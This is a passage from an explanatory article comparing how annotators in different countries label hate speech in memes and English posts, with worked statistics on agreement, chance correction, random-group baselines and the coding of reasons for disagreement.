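# Why Annotators in Different Countries Label Hate Speech Differently

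## How hate speech is labelled and how countries are compared

Hate speech is communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of who they are. Social media companies detect it with software trained on posts and memes that people, called annotators, have individually marked as hate speech or not. When researchers show the same items to annotators in several countries, the labels often differ by country. A filter trained on one country's labels therefore applies that country's judgement even when it is used elsewhere.

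Developers use software to detect hate speech because humans cannot inspect every post on the internet, as *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) points out. That paper introduced a widely used set of about 10,000 labelled memes. Developers use such labels to train a model and then to test it by counting how often its answers match the annotators'. In both steps, they treat the annotators' answers as correct. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these labels contain choices about what is harmful, and that models trained on them reproduce those choices.

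Studies differ a good deal in who their annotators are. Kiela's team at Facebook hired an outside company, whose staff trained for four hours on a fixed definition and then did three pilot rounds with feedback. Studies that compare countries mostly use crowdworkers, people who sign up on a website for short paid tasks. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, hired 445 crowdworkers at £10.65 an hour to label 300 memes in the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, hired 1,061 to label the 1,580 English posts in the CREHate dataset, in Australia, the UK, Singapore, the US and South Africa. Both teams asked for people who held the country's nationality and had spent most of their lives there. They gave the annotators a definition and some worked examples, and left the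 rest to their judgement.

Light instruction is an advantage when comparing countries. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) observe in *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, that small, trained groups of annotators suit researchers who want one reading of the rules, while large crowds suit those who want to record how opinions vary. Hours of training would have removed some of the differences that Bui's and Lee's teams set out to measure. According to the survey, the creators of 78 of the 135 datasets report nothing about who the annotators were, so those datasets can't be used to compare countries.

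### The definition and its soft words

Both cross-country studies use the definition of hate speech from the United Nations web page *Understanding hate speech*. It covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are", which includes their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor".

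Several of these words require the annotator to make a judgement. The page explains "pejorative" as prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning, and "discriminatory" as biased, bigoted or intolerant, which replaces one judgement with another. Two annotators can both follow the definition and still disagree about whether a joke that people from some country are stingy is demeaning or affectionate. "Other identity factor" is even broader. The United Nations adds language, social origin, disability, health status and sexual orientation, "among many others", so the annotator has to decide whether being a feminist or a police officer counts.

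Speech about states, public officials, religious leaders or the tenets of a faith does not count as hate speech. These exclusions are not in the defining sentence, so an annotator who reads only that sentence will miss them. They are also hard to apply, because mocking Muslims counts but mocking a belief of Islam does not, and a meme can easily do both. The topics that Bui and colleagues chose include Islam, Christianity, Judaism, feminism and the police, so a fair number of their memes come close to these exclusions.

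Kiela and colleagues define hate speech differently. They count an attack only if it is violent or dehumanising, states that a group is inferior, calls for its exclusion or segregation, or mocks a hate crime, so the stingy joke might well not count. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the UN page, and 23 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed came with no definition. Using the same definition in every country therefore removes disagreement caused by different rules, but readers still judge for themselves what is "demeaning".

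### Hateful, offensive and toxic

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) counts a text as hate speech only if it attacks someone for a protected characteristic. A text that doesn't may still be abusive or offensive, like an obscenity shouted at a referee. Hate speech can also be polite, as in a courteous essay arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote. Toxicity is a looser term, common in datasets of online comments, for many kinds of rude or abusive language.

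The distinction matters because the study with the widest range of countries measures offensiveness. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half first read a note that described extremely offensive language in terms of profanity, rudeness and hurtful words meant to insult. The other half used their own idea of "offensive". The comments came from two collections that earlier annotators had scored for toxicity. Differences between countries in these ratings may reflect attitudes to swearing, so the study is only indirect evidence about hate speech.

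Herrmann and colleagues labelled 2,030 memes from the Facebook set twice, once for rude tone and once for intolerant content, meaning content that attacks groups or pluralism. They found both in 31% of the memes and neither in 50%. Another 13% were rude but not intolerant, and 6% were intolerant but civil. Judging content by tone alone would therefore have been wrong for about one meme in five.

### How a meme makes its meaning

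Many internet memes combine an image template that thousands of people reuse with a caption that one user writes. Kiela and colleagues show how the picture can change the caption's meaning with the example "look how many people love you", which is kind over a picture of a crowd but insulting over a tumbleweed in an empty desert, though neither the words nor the plant is insulting alone. For their dataset, they made harmless versions of hateful memes by changing only the picture or only the text until the label changed.

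Bui and colleagues also looked for captions that are hateful only when combined with their image. They took captions from a website where users write their own text on shared templates, and used a language model, Llama 3, to find those it classed as hateful with a description of the image and harmless without it. They dropped captions that relied on wordplay, which does not translate, and had native speakers correct machine translations of the rest into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. The best AI model in their tests matched the US labels on 75.8% of the memes when it saw the whole meme and on 65.4% when it had only the caption, so the images did carry information.

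Viewers also bring knowledge that is in neither the image nor the text of a meme, which can lead annotators in different countries to label it differently. For example, only the German annotators labelled a meme about being "just in time" for New Year in Cologne as hate speech.

### From five votes to a percentage

In both cross-country studies, an annotator can answer "hate speech", "non-hate speech" or "I don't know". The researchers collect at least five usable votes per item from each country and take the majority as the country label. To break ties, Bui and colleagues recruit more annotators. The pairwise agreement between two countries is the share of items on which their country labels match. An invented example with five memes shows the calculation.

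| Meme | Votes in country A (hate–not) | Label A | Votes in country B (hate–not) | Label B | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | hate | 4–1 | hate | yes |
| 2 | 3–2 | hate | 2–3 | not hate | no |
| 3 | 5–0 | hate | 0–5 | not hate | no |
| 4 | 1–4 | not hate | 0–5 | not hate | yes |
| 5 | 3–2 | hate | 5–0 | hate | yes |

The labels match on three of the five memes, so pairwise agreement is 60%. Memes 2 and 3 lower it by the same amount, although the disagreement is larger on meme 3, where annotators within each country are unanimous but the two countries choose opposite labels. On meme 2 the countries differ by one vote, and their labels would match if one person in country A had answered differently. The countries differ by two votes on meme 5, more than on meme 2, but still count as agreeing.

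When opinion on an item is closely divided, two countries can end up with different labels even if their populations hold the same views. Suppose that in both countries exactly 60% of people would call a certain meme hateful. A panel of five drawn at random reaches a "hate" majority about 68% of the time, so two such panels, one from each country, produce different labels about 43% of the time. For a meme that 90% of people in both countries find hateful, the panels differ less than 2% of the time. Pairwise agreement therefore depends heavily on how many contested items a dataset contains, and Bui and colleagues included some on purpose. The two annotators in a first screening had disagreed on a fifth of the memes in their dataset. For this reason, they compare the agreement between countries with a random-group baseline, which is the agreement between groups of annotators drawn from all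 the countries mixed together.

Majority voting is common well beyond these studies. Wang and colleagues found a simple majority rule in 48 of their 135 datasets, and they object that it assumes a true answer exists and that the majority reliably finds it. Using a separate majority label for each country relaxes this assumption somewhat, because the true answer can then differ between Germany and India, but it still discards the minority's votes within each country.

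### Correcting for chance: kappa and alpha

Raw agreement flatters annotators. Two people who each mark half of all memes as hateful by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, subtracts that share:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. When Herrmann and colleagues compared an expert with a less experienced annotator on rude tone, the two agreed on 71% of the memes, but kappa was 0.39. These figures imply an expected agreement of about 52%, so the pair achieved 19 of the 48 percentage points possible above chance.

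Crowdsourced studies need something more flexible, because many people take part and each labels only some of the items. Krippendorff's alpha handles both. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, writes it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means that annotators never disagree, and 0 means that they disagree as often as chance would predict. Kappa can be rearranged into the same form, but the two measures differ in how they estimate chance and how many annotators they allow.

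Alpha measures how much annotators within each country agree. Bui and colleagues report values from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the US, and Lee and colleagues from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the US. Bui and colleagues take their values as a sign of consensus within each culture because earlier hate speech studies found no higher agreement. That reading is generous because, with votes split roughly evenly between hate and not hate, an alpha of 0.47 means that two Americans picked at random differ on about one meme in four, and 0.39 means that two Mexicans differ on about three in ten. Trained annotators with a stricter definition can agree more often. Kiela and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68, though on different memes and with a different statistic.

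Pairwise agreement between countries is not corrected for chance. If two countries each label half the memes as hate speech, unrelated labels would match on 50% of them, so the baseline for agreement is about 50%, not zero.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

These researchers want to study culture, but they record nationality, residence and language instead. This substitution is normal in the field. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers on language models, found that 37 used region as the marker of culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. In the survey *CultureMINE* (2026), language is the main marker in 72.8% of papers and geography in 22.2%. Convenience explains much of this, since a recruiter can check where someone lives far more easily than what they grew up believing. Country is also a practical category because laws on speech mostly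 apply only within national borders.

One objection to comparing countries is that nations are political units with many cultures inside them. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises tests of AI models that assign norms by country and so hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. Both hate speech teams accept this point. Lee and colleagues call nationality a starting point and name Singapore, with its Chinese, Malay and Indian populations, as a place where differences within the country should be studied. The two studies also treat language differently. All of Lee's annotators read the same English posts, so language stays fixed while the country changes. In the meme study, the language changes with the country, so comparing Germany with Mexico also means comparing German captions with Spanish ones.

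A country's annotators are not a representative sample of its population. In the meme study, 64% of the German annotators and 74% of the Mexican ones were in their twenties, compared with 29% of the Americans, so some apparent differences between countries could be due to age. About 94% of the 66 Indian annotators held at least a bachelor's degree. About 61% were Hindu and 21% Muslim, so a panel of five from this pool has, on average, one Muslim member. If the other four outvote that person on a meme about Muslims, the Indian label will be the same as if all five had agreed.

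## How often countries disagree about the same memes and posts

In the meme study, pairs of countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes on average. In CREHate, the dataset of English posts, the average was 78.8%. Both percentages depend on which items the researchers picked and whom they asked to label them.

### Finding memes for five countries

Bui and colleagues began with five subjects on which they expected culture to influence opinion: religion, nationality, ethnicity, LGBTQ+ and political issues. They divided each subject into topics. For example, the nationalities are those of the five countries in the study, and the political topics come from a Pew Research Center list of cultural issues in the 2024 US election. For each topic, they searched a captioning website for image templates with keywords such as "german" or "police" in their names, and kept the three with the most user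 captions.

The study kept a topic only if it had three templates with at least ten usable captions each. Immigration, Hinduism, Buddhism and every LGBTQ+ topic except "transgender" did not meet this requirement. Because the website is mostly in English, the study covers Christianity, Islam and Judaism but not Hinduism, although India is one of its five countries.

The researchers kept a caption only if two fluent English speakers both found no wordplay in it, which left 450 captions on 45 templates. They translated these with Google Translate, and two native speakers of each language corrected the translations over two rounds. The researchers asked them to keep the meaning and tone, adapt idioms where necessary, and not worry about perfect grammar, since memes rarely have it. They then printed the new captions onto the original images, so each meme exists in five versions with the same picture.

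Before the main labelling, the researchers ran a small trial to balance the set. They divided the 450 memes into five parts, gave each part to ten people from one country, and collected two votes per meme. They used these votes to choose the final 300 memes. Both trial annotators had voted "hate speech" on 40% of the chosen memes and "non-hate speech" on another 40%, and they had disagreed on the remaining 20%.

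### Recruiting and checking the annotators

For the main round, Bui and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Besides nationality and long residence, they required annotators to be native speakers, to live in the country and to describe themselves as belonging to only one culture. Excluding people with ties to two cultures makes the contrast between countries sharper than it would be in the general population. The team ran out of eligible people for India and China, so they began to accept some who lived elsewhere. They still found only 66 Indian and 70 Chinese annotators, compared with just over 100 for each of the other countries.

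Every batch of memes contained four attention checks. One required the annotator to pick a particular answer, and the other three repeated example memes that the instructions had labelled and explained. The researchers threw out a batch if the annotator failed the first check or more than one of the other three. This catches people who click at random, but it also removes anyone who read the explanations and still disagreed, so it may raise agreement a little.

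### Results for the memes

By majority vote, annotators in the US labelled 51% of the memes as hate speech, compared with 55% in Mexico, 59% in Germany, 60% in India and 63% in China. The difference between countries was significant in a chi-squared test, which checks whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. The US and Germany agreed most often, on 78% of the memes, and the US and India least often, on 67%.

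All five countries gave the same label to 44% of the memes. Four agreed on another 30%, and the last 26% split three to two. (These shares imply an average pairwise agreement of about 72%, not 74%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, but it is too small to change the picture.)

Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement between countries, even though the US hate rate is at the lenient end. India's rate is nine percentage points higher than the American one, yet the two countries disagree on 33% of the memes. This means that India labelled about 21% of the memes as hate speech when the US did not, and the US labelled about 12% as hate speech when India did not. Making an American filter stricter would therefore not make it match India's labels, because it would still remove memes that Indian annotators accept.

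These percentages include agreement that would occur by chance. If each country counts as a single annotator, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.56 for the US and Germany and 0.34 for the US and India. The gap between the best and worst pairs is wider on this measure than in the raw percentages (78% and 67%).

### Agreement by subject

Agreement also varies with what the meme is about. The table adds the number of memes behind each figure.

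| Subject | Memes | Average agreement | Highest pair | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 61 | 78% | US–Germany, 83% | US–India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 81 | 77% | US–Germany, 81% | US–India, 70% |
| Political issues | 44 | 75% | US–Germany, 77% | US–China, 61% |
| Nationality | 95 | 69% | US–Germany, 72% | US–India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 19 | 61% | US–Germany, 73% | US–China, 42% |

Bui and colleagues take the low LGBTQ+ figure as a sign of deeper sensitivities and differing norms. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the figure rests on 19 memes about transgender people, made from only three templates. The 42% for the US and China means they agreed on 8 of the 19, and changing one label would move that percentage by five points. Even if the memes were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that pair would run from about 23% to 64%. The figure also doesn't measure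 attitudes to gay or bisexual people, since the set had no memes about them.

The result for nationality is more reliable because it is based on 95 memes from 15 templates. Agreement on these memes is nine points lower than on the religion memes, which is a little surprising given how often people name religion as the sensitive subject. But the religion memes cover only three faiths, and a set that included jokes about Hinduism might give a different result.

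### The same English posts in five countries

Lee and colleagues removed translation as a factor by using English posts and annotators from English-speaking countries. They took 980 of their 1,580 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, an earlier collection of mostly North American material from Reddit, Twitter and the hate sites Gab and Stormfront. They balanced the sample across the kinds of people the posts target, with about two hateful posts for every harmless one.

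To offset the American tilt, the researchers gathered the other 600 posts in Australia, the UK, Singapore and South Africa, 150 from each. Local people first named groups often attacked in their country and the words used against them, until each country had at least 20 keywords. The researchers searched local Reddit forums and the YouTube channels of local news outlets for these keywords. They then drew 300 comments per country and had two people from that country give initial votes on each. For each country, they kept 50 comments with two "hate" votes, 50 with one and 50 with none. The initial annotators had therefore disagreed on a third of the local posts, compared with a fifth of the memes.

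The labelling differed from the meme study in a few ways that could affect the results:

- The definition on the guideline page, which also came from the United Nations, spoke of offensive discourse about "inherent characteristics" that may threaten social peace.
- Annotators were to label from their "cultural perspectives" and to "think how the people from your nationality would think". This asks for a guess about compatriots as well as an opinion, and someone with unusual views might suppress them.
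- Annotators had to pass all four attention checks, and nobody could supply more than 5% of the labels.
- Recruitment went through Prolific in Australia, the UK and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the US, and a service called Tictag in Singapore.

Using different recruitment sites in different countries is a weakness, because each site attracts its own kind of person. Only 3% of the American annotators were in their twenties, compared with 60% of the Singaporeans and 73% of the South Africans. Age could explain some of the differences between countries, as in the meme study, and so could the recruitment site.

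All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Pairwise agreement ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK. In eight of the ten pairs, one country labelled significantly more posts as hate speech than the other did.

Lee and colleagues compare these figures with an index of cultural distance based on survey scores for values. Across the ten pairs, agreement tends to fall as distance grows, with a correlation of −0.66. Singapore's four pairs have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, and the other six are all below 0.5, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between Singapore and the other countries. The pattern does not hold within Singapore's four pairs, where South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index but agrees with it least.

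### American posts and local posts

Average agreement was 80% on the posts from the mainly American collection and 76% on those gathered in the other four countries. Lee and colleagues also measured how much two countries' hate labels overlap by dividing the number of posts both labelled hateful by the average number each labelled hateful. The overlap was 0.80 for the mainly American collection and 0.68 for the posts from the other four countries. For non-hate labels, it was about 0.81 in both sets.

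Countries may disagree partly because local posts depend on knowledge that outsiders lack. One British post uses "pikey", a slur for Travellers. Annotators in four countries labelled the post as hate speech, but those in Australia did not.

There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. First, the researchers reserved a third of the local set for posts that had already divided people in the country of origin, but set no such quota for the American set. That alone would be expected to lower agreement on the local posts. Second, overlap tends to fall when a label becomes rarer, which partly explains the drop. The reported scores imply that countries labelled about 37% of the local posts as hate speech, compared with about 50% of the American ones. A gap remains after correcting for chance, with a kappa of roughly 0.49 for the local posts and 0.61 for the American ones.

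Second, agreement was lowest on the Australian posts (73%) and the British ones (75%), and higher on those from Singapore (78%) and South Africa (79%). If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, the order should be different, because South African politics should confuse an American at least as much as Australian slang does.

Some annotators were confused by the posts, but the agreement figures leave out their "I don't know" answers. Australians gave that answer about 14% of the time on South African posts, compared with about 4% for South Africans. The researchers collected votes until they had five usable ones, so the Australian label on a South African post comes only from people who felt able to judge it.

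### Building a random-group baseline

To find out how often groups of five would disagree if country made no difference, both teams regrouped the votes they already had. Lee and colleagues did it like this:

1. Take the 25 votes on one post, five from each country, and ignore where they came from.
2. Draw two groups of five votes at random and find the majority label in each.
3. Record whether the two labels match.
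4. Repeat this for all 1,580 posts and calculate the share of matches.
5. Do the whole procedure 100,000 times, which gives 100,000 agreement figures.

These figures show the level of agreement between groups formed without regard to nationality. Their mean was 81%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so about 95% of them lay between 79% and 83%. Bui and colleagues repeated the procedure 30,000 times on their memes and got a mean of 79% and a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which gives a range of about 75% to 83%. Their range is wider mainly because they had 300 items instead of 1,580.

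An invented example shows why the comparison works. Suppose that a meme gets 15 votes for "hate speech" and 10 against.

| How the votes fall | Country pairs that agree | Chance that two random groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three countries vote 5–0, two vote 0–5 | 4 of 10 | 51% |
| All five countries vote 3–2 | 10 of 10 | 51% |

The random groups give the same result in both rows because their result depends only on the total number of votes. Agreement between countries also depends on how the votes cluster by country. When agreement between countries is well below the random figure over hundreds of items, people from the same country must be voting alike more often than people in a random group would.

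In the meme study, agreement is significantly below the baseline for seven of the ten pairs of countries, which are the six pairs without Germany plus Germany and India. Agreement between the US and India is about six standard deviations below the mean, and agreement between Germany and India is about five and a half below. Germany's agreement with the US, Mexico and China is within the range for random groups.

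In CREHate, agreement between Singapore and South Africa is 8.4 standard deviations below the mean for pairs of random groups, and agreement between Singapore and the UK is 5.0 below. Two pairs are above the mean, the US and the UK by 1.8 and Australia and the UK by 3.2. Two similar countries can agree more often than two random groups because the random groups mix people from all five countries and so contain some national differences.

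A gap of many standard deviations can still be a small disagreement. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa is only seven percentage points below its baseline, while agreement between the US and India is twelve points below. The Singapore and South Africa gap is larger in standard deviations because CREHate has more items, which makes the random figures vary less. Across all pairs, agreement averages about two points below the baseline for the posts and five for the memes.

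The baseline also understates the effect that unusually strict annotators can have on a country's labels. The researchers redraw the random groups for every item, which scatters a strict person's votes across many groups, whereas in the real data those votes all count towards one country. The 66 Indian annotators supplied at least 1,500 votes, or about 23 each, so a few strict people could have pushed up India's labels on many memes. The standard deviation does not account for this or for the choice of memes. With 300 memes, a figure of 67% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points, and probably more, because many memes share a template. On a new set of memes, the US and India would very likely still disagree more than random groups, but not necessarily on a third of them.

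### What the choice of items does to the figures

The hate rates of 51% to 63% don't measure how much hate speech people see online. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets that represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful, so hate speech is around 200 times as common in the meme set as it was among those tweets.

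Agreement would also look quite different on ordinary content, where nearly everything is harmless. If annotators in two countries labelled 0.29% of tweets as hateful in each country, with no overlap, they would still agree on 99.4% of tweets. That percentage wouldn't show whether they share an idea of hate speech. Researchers therefore need a set with plenty of hateful and borderline items, but the percentage of agreement they find applies only to that set.

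The selected items are more realistic as a sample of what moderators see. When Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets with detection software, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%, and near the very top they were mixed with many tweets that were merely offensive. A moderator reviewing tweets in that order faces many close calls, so a disagreement rate measured on close calls is relevant to that work. Neither cross-country study sampled from a real queue, though, so their results don't directly give the rate of disagreement between, say, American and Indian moderators.

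Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) object in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* that the Multi3Hate memes began as English material, which limits how much local humour and symbolism they can contain. This could lower the measured agreement, because German or Chinese annotators may misread an American joke. It could also raise it, because the set lacks memes full of local references, which might divide the countries more.

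They instead use memes that people made in each language, and assemble six such datasets. Hate speech makes up 13% of the Arabic set, 50% of the Italian one and 58% of the German one. We can't attribute those differences to national attitudes, because each set has its own memes, labels and selection method. The translated memes may be less authentic, but they let Bui's team compare five countries' judgements of the same material.

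### Newer datasets and the search for a replication

Nobody appears to have had new annotators from the same countries relabel either dataset. The closest thing to a check is *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), which screened 1,062 records and found only eight datasets of safety ratings that recorded both where the raters came from and their age, gender or other characteristics. CREHate and the 21-country offensiveness ratings are among them.

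For each dataset, the researchers built a statistical model that estimates how strict each rater is and how objectionable each item is. They then tested whether adding the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, improved the model. It did for six of the eight datasets, including the offensiveness ratings, but not for CREHate.

This result is compatible with the agreement figures for CREHate, because the test measures whether raters from one zone are stricter overall. Two countries can be equally strict and still object to different posts, as the American and Indian labels on the memes partly show. The result does cast some doubt on the finding that one country labelled more posts as hate speech in eight of the ten pairs. That comparison takes the country labels as given, while Saakyan and colleagues allow for the chance that a country's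 panel happened to include some strict individuals. But their zones are broader than countries, so their model could miss a difference between, say, Australia and the US.

They separately estimate that about 10% of the items in the datasets they examined are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters from only some cultures would probably label them safe even though people from another culture find them unsafe. The figure covers several kinds of harmful content, not only hate speech.

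Several newer datasets involve more than one country but can't serve as replications. In CulturalFrames (2025), a collection of AI-generated images, raters from each culture judged their own set of items. DIVE (2025) had 636 people rate about a thousand AI-generated images but did not balance the raters by culture. GENDIS (2026) contains 3,200 YouTube comments each from India, Kenya and Nigeria, with labels for how gender is discussed. Each country again has its own comments, so a difference in labels could come from the comments or from the annotators.

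Annotators can agree much more closely when they are trained. For *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), three native Arabic speakers labelled 5,000 memes after several rounds of training, during which the researchers also refined the guidelines. Their kappa on whether a meme was hateful was 0.91, compared with alphas of 0.39 to 0.47 within individual countries in the meme study. The two studies used different statistics and memes, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, it suggests that a good part of the disagreement among untrained annotators comes from interpreting the task differently, and that a multi-country study with trained annotators might find fewer differences between countries.

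## How the reasons for disagreement are collected and coded

To find out why annotators in two countries label the same item differently, researchers can ask people for explanations or look for likely causes in the item itself. They then sort these reasons into categories, which is called coding. Both cross-country studies did this. Bui and colleagues traced about 85% of the disagreements between US and Indian annotators over memes to cultural differences, while Lee and colleagues coded English posts and found that sarcasm was the most common reason. Much of this difference comes from how the two teams asked the question.

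### From written explanations to six themes

Bui's team examined the reasons for disagreement only between the US and India, the pair of countries with the lowest agreement. They recruited seven bicultural annotators, each of whom spoke Hindi and English and was a native of one country living in the other. The researchers showed them memes whose American and Indian labels differed and asked them to explain the difference in their own words.

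One author then summarised each explanation in keywords, which produced 37 codes, or short tags for reasons. This is called inductive or "bottom-up" coding because the categories come from the answers rather than from a theory chosen in advance. A hired annotator independently assigned the same codes to the explanations, and the researchers grouped the codes into six themes.

The table shows the published shares. The sample explanations are invented to show roughly what each theme covers. The last two columns are calculated, as explained in the next part.

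| Themes | Invented examples of explanations | Published share | Implied number of memes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity around minority groups; social norms and cultural values | "Americans worry more about jokes at this group's expense"; "Indians would find it shameful to mock someone's parents" | 53.6% together | 52 | 44–63% |
| Historical and political context; non-existing stereotypes | "Indians wouldn't know the American court case behind this"; "nobody in India thinks of Germans that way" | 31% together | 30 | 23–41% |
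| Annotation ambiguity | "It could go either way" | 10.3% | 10 | 6–18% |
| Language error | "The Hindi caption is harsher than the English one" | 5.2% | 5 | 2–12% |

Bui and colleagues regard the four themes in the first two rows as cultural. They suggest that "annotation ambiguity" comes from noise in the labelling or from annotators' personal preferences.

### How many memes the percentages represent

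The counts in the table are an inference, because the published results are percentages. Of all totals up to 100, only 97 memes can produce all four figures, as 52, 30, 10 and 5. The random-group baseline points to the same total. Agreement between the US and India lies 5.97 standard deviations below the baseline's mean (79 − 5.97 × 1.9), which puts it at about 67.7%, or 203 of the 300 memes, and leaves 97 on which the countries disagree. (The paper gives the agreement as 67%, so Bui's team may have dropped the decimals instead of rounding.)

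The researchers appear to have coded every meme on which the two countries disagreed and given each one a single theme. With only 97 memes, the shares are imprecise. The confidence intervals treat the 97 as a random sample of the memes that would divide Americans and Indians. Minority sensitivity and social norms together could account for anywhere from somewhat less than half to nearly two thirds of such disagreements. The interval for all four cultural themes combined is 76% to 90%.

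These intervals are too narrow, because many of the memes share an image template and only seven people wrote the explanations. If each meme had one explanation, each person wrote about 14 of them. One person who tended to attribute disagreements to religion could then have shifted the results by several percentage points. The intervals also depend on a much bigger assumption, that every explanation was correct and the coders understood it.

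### Problems with asking people why

The bicultural annotators had to guess why a panel of strangers in each country had voted as it did, and they may have relied on general ideas about Americans and Indians. They also differ from the panel members, who had to identify with only one culture. An Indian who has moved to the US may be very good at noticing contrasts between the two countries, but may also exaggerate them or remember India as it was some years ago.

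The question was also leading. The bicultural annotators knew that the labels differed by country, and by asking them why, the researchers invited an answer about the countries, which most people can think of. But some of the differences must have been due to who happened to be on the panel, since even the random groups disagreed on about 63 of the 300 memes, compared with 97 for the US and India.

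The comparison suggests that chance played a part in many more disagreements than the 10 coded as annotation ambiguity. It doesn't show that 63 of the 97 were accidental, because the random groups also contained some national differences. When a single vote decided a meme's label in each country, a bicultural annotator could give a plausible cultural reason for a result that one different voter would have reversed. That reason might be true of the two countries in general without explaining those particular votes.

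The paper reports no agreement score for the two people who assigned the codes, so readers can't tell how often they chose the same one. With 37 codes for 97 memes, each code applied to fewer than three memes on average, which leaves few examples to show how similar codes differ. The published list has 38 entries because it includes nudity twice.

Some codes could also belong to several themes. Suppose an explanation is that Indians would object to a half-dressed woman next to a religious symbol. A coder could classify this under women, religion or nudity, and then under minority sensitivity or social norms. The choice affects the balance between the cultural themes but not their combined share. Coders would have to move 34 of the 82 memes out of the cultural themes for that share to fall below half. Disagreement about codes is therefore unlikely to overturn the main result, although a bias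 in the explanations could.

Finally, cultural explanations were most likely to be right for the US and India, so the shares may not apply to other pairs of countries. The US and Germany would have made a useful comparison, because they disagreed about as often as random groups. If German-American annotators had also given cultural reasons for 85% of those disagreements, that would suggest people offer such reasons whether or not culture is the cause.

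### Looking for causes in the text

Another approach is to skip the explanations and examine the items. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, did this with English tweets about Covid-19, US elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not offensive. The researchers took 2,574 tweets on which the vote had split three to two or four to one, and a trained linguist assigned each to one of four categories:

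- **Sloppy annotation** means that a label is plainly wrong, as when someone marks a harmless remark about art as offensive.
- **Ambiguity** covers texts with more than one possible meaning. Its subtypes are sarcasm, wordplay, analogy, rhetorical questions, false assertions and reported speech.
- **Missing information** covers texts that are hard to interpret because of slang or errors, unclear references such as "this guy", or a missing part of the conversation.
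- **Subjectivity** covers texts that people judge by their own beliefs or sensitivities. Its subtypes are personal bias, swearing and threats.

The linguist added a second cause for about 40% of the tweets, most often pairing subjectivity with missing information. The published shares count only the cause that the linguist considered most likely. Bui's themes also add up to 100%, with each meme counted under a single theme. If memes have several causes as often as these tweets, Bui's figures omit at least one cause for about 40% of the memes.

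A second linguist independently coded 200 of the tweets, and agreement between the two linguists was well above chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.591). Still, even with written guidelines, the two specialists often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. Because the second linguist coded only 200 tweets, most of the 2,574 codes come from one person.

Lee and colleagues later applied the same categories to disagreements between countries. The five countries' labels differed on 692 of the 1,580 posts in CREHate. The researchers drew 400 of these at random, 200 from the mainly American collection and 50 from each of the four local ones. Two of the researchers discussed how to apply the definitions, coded all 400 posts and reached a kappa of 0.556. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on every post.

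| Main cause | Sandri: tweets that divided individuals | Lee: posts that divided countries |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Ambiguity | 19.5% | 44.3% |
| Missing information | 14.0% | 18.2%, together with sloppy annotation |
| Sloppy annotation | 0.5% | see above |

In Lee's sample, only 27 more posts were coded as ambiguity than as subjectivity. If the kappa of 0.556 refers to these four categories, the two authors initially chose different ones for roughly 110 posts. Which of these two categories is largest therefore depends partly on how they settled those cases in discussion.

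The texts in each dataset probably explain much of the difference between the columns. Sandri and colleagues could not observe anyone's personal bias, so they instructed coders to infer it from divisive topics or from words such as "racist" and "liar". Under that rule, a collection of tweets about elections and protests will show a high rate of personal bias whoever labels it. Within CREHate, Lee's team likewise found more personal bias in the local posts, many of which are comments on news videos, and more wordplay and swearing in the mainly American collection.

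A more basic weakness is the lack of a control group. The linguist coded only disputed tweets, so nobody knows how often undisputed tweets have the same features. One tweet that Sandri and colleagues print contains a swear word, and all five crowdworkers labelled it offensive. If swearing were just as common in undisputed tweets, its presence in disputed tweets would not explain the disagreement. The same objection applies to sarcasm in CREHate.

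The very low figure for sloppy annotation may be an underestimate. Sandri and colleagues attribute it to strict quality checks when the tweets were first labelled, which is probably part of the reason. But a coder can recognise carelessness only if the label is obviously wrong. When someone clicks at random on a borderline tweet, either label looks defensible, and the coder will put the disagreement down to the text or the annotator's opinions instead.

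### Missing information and real differences of opinion

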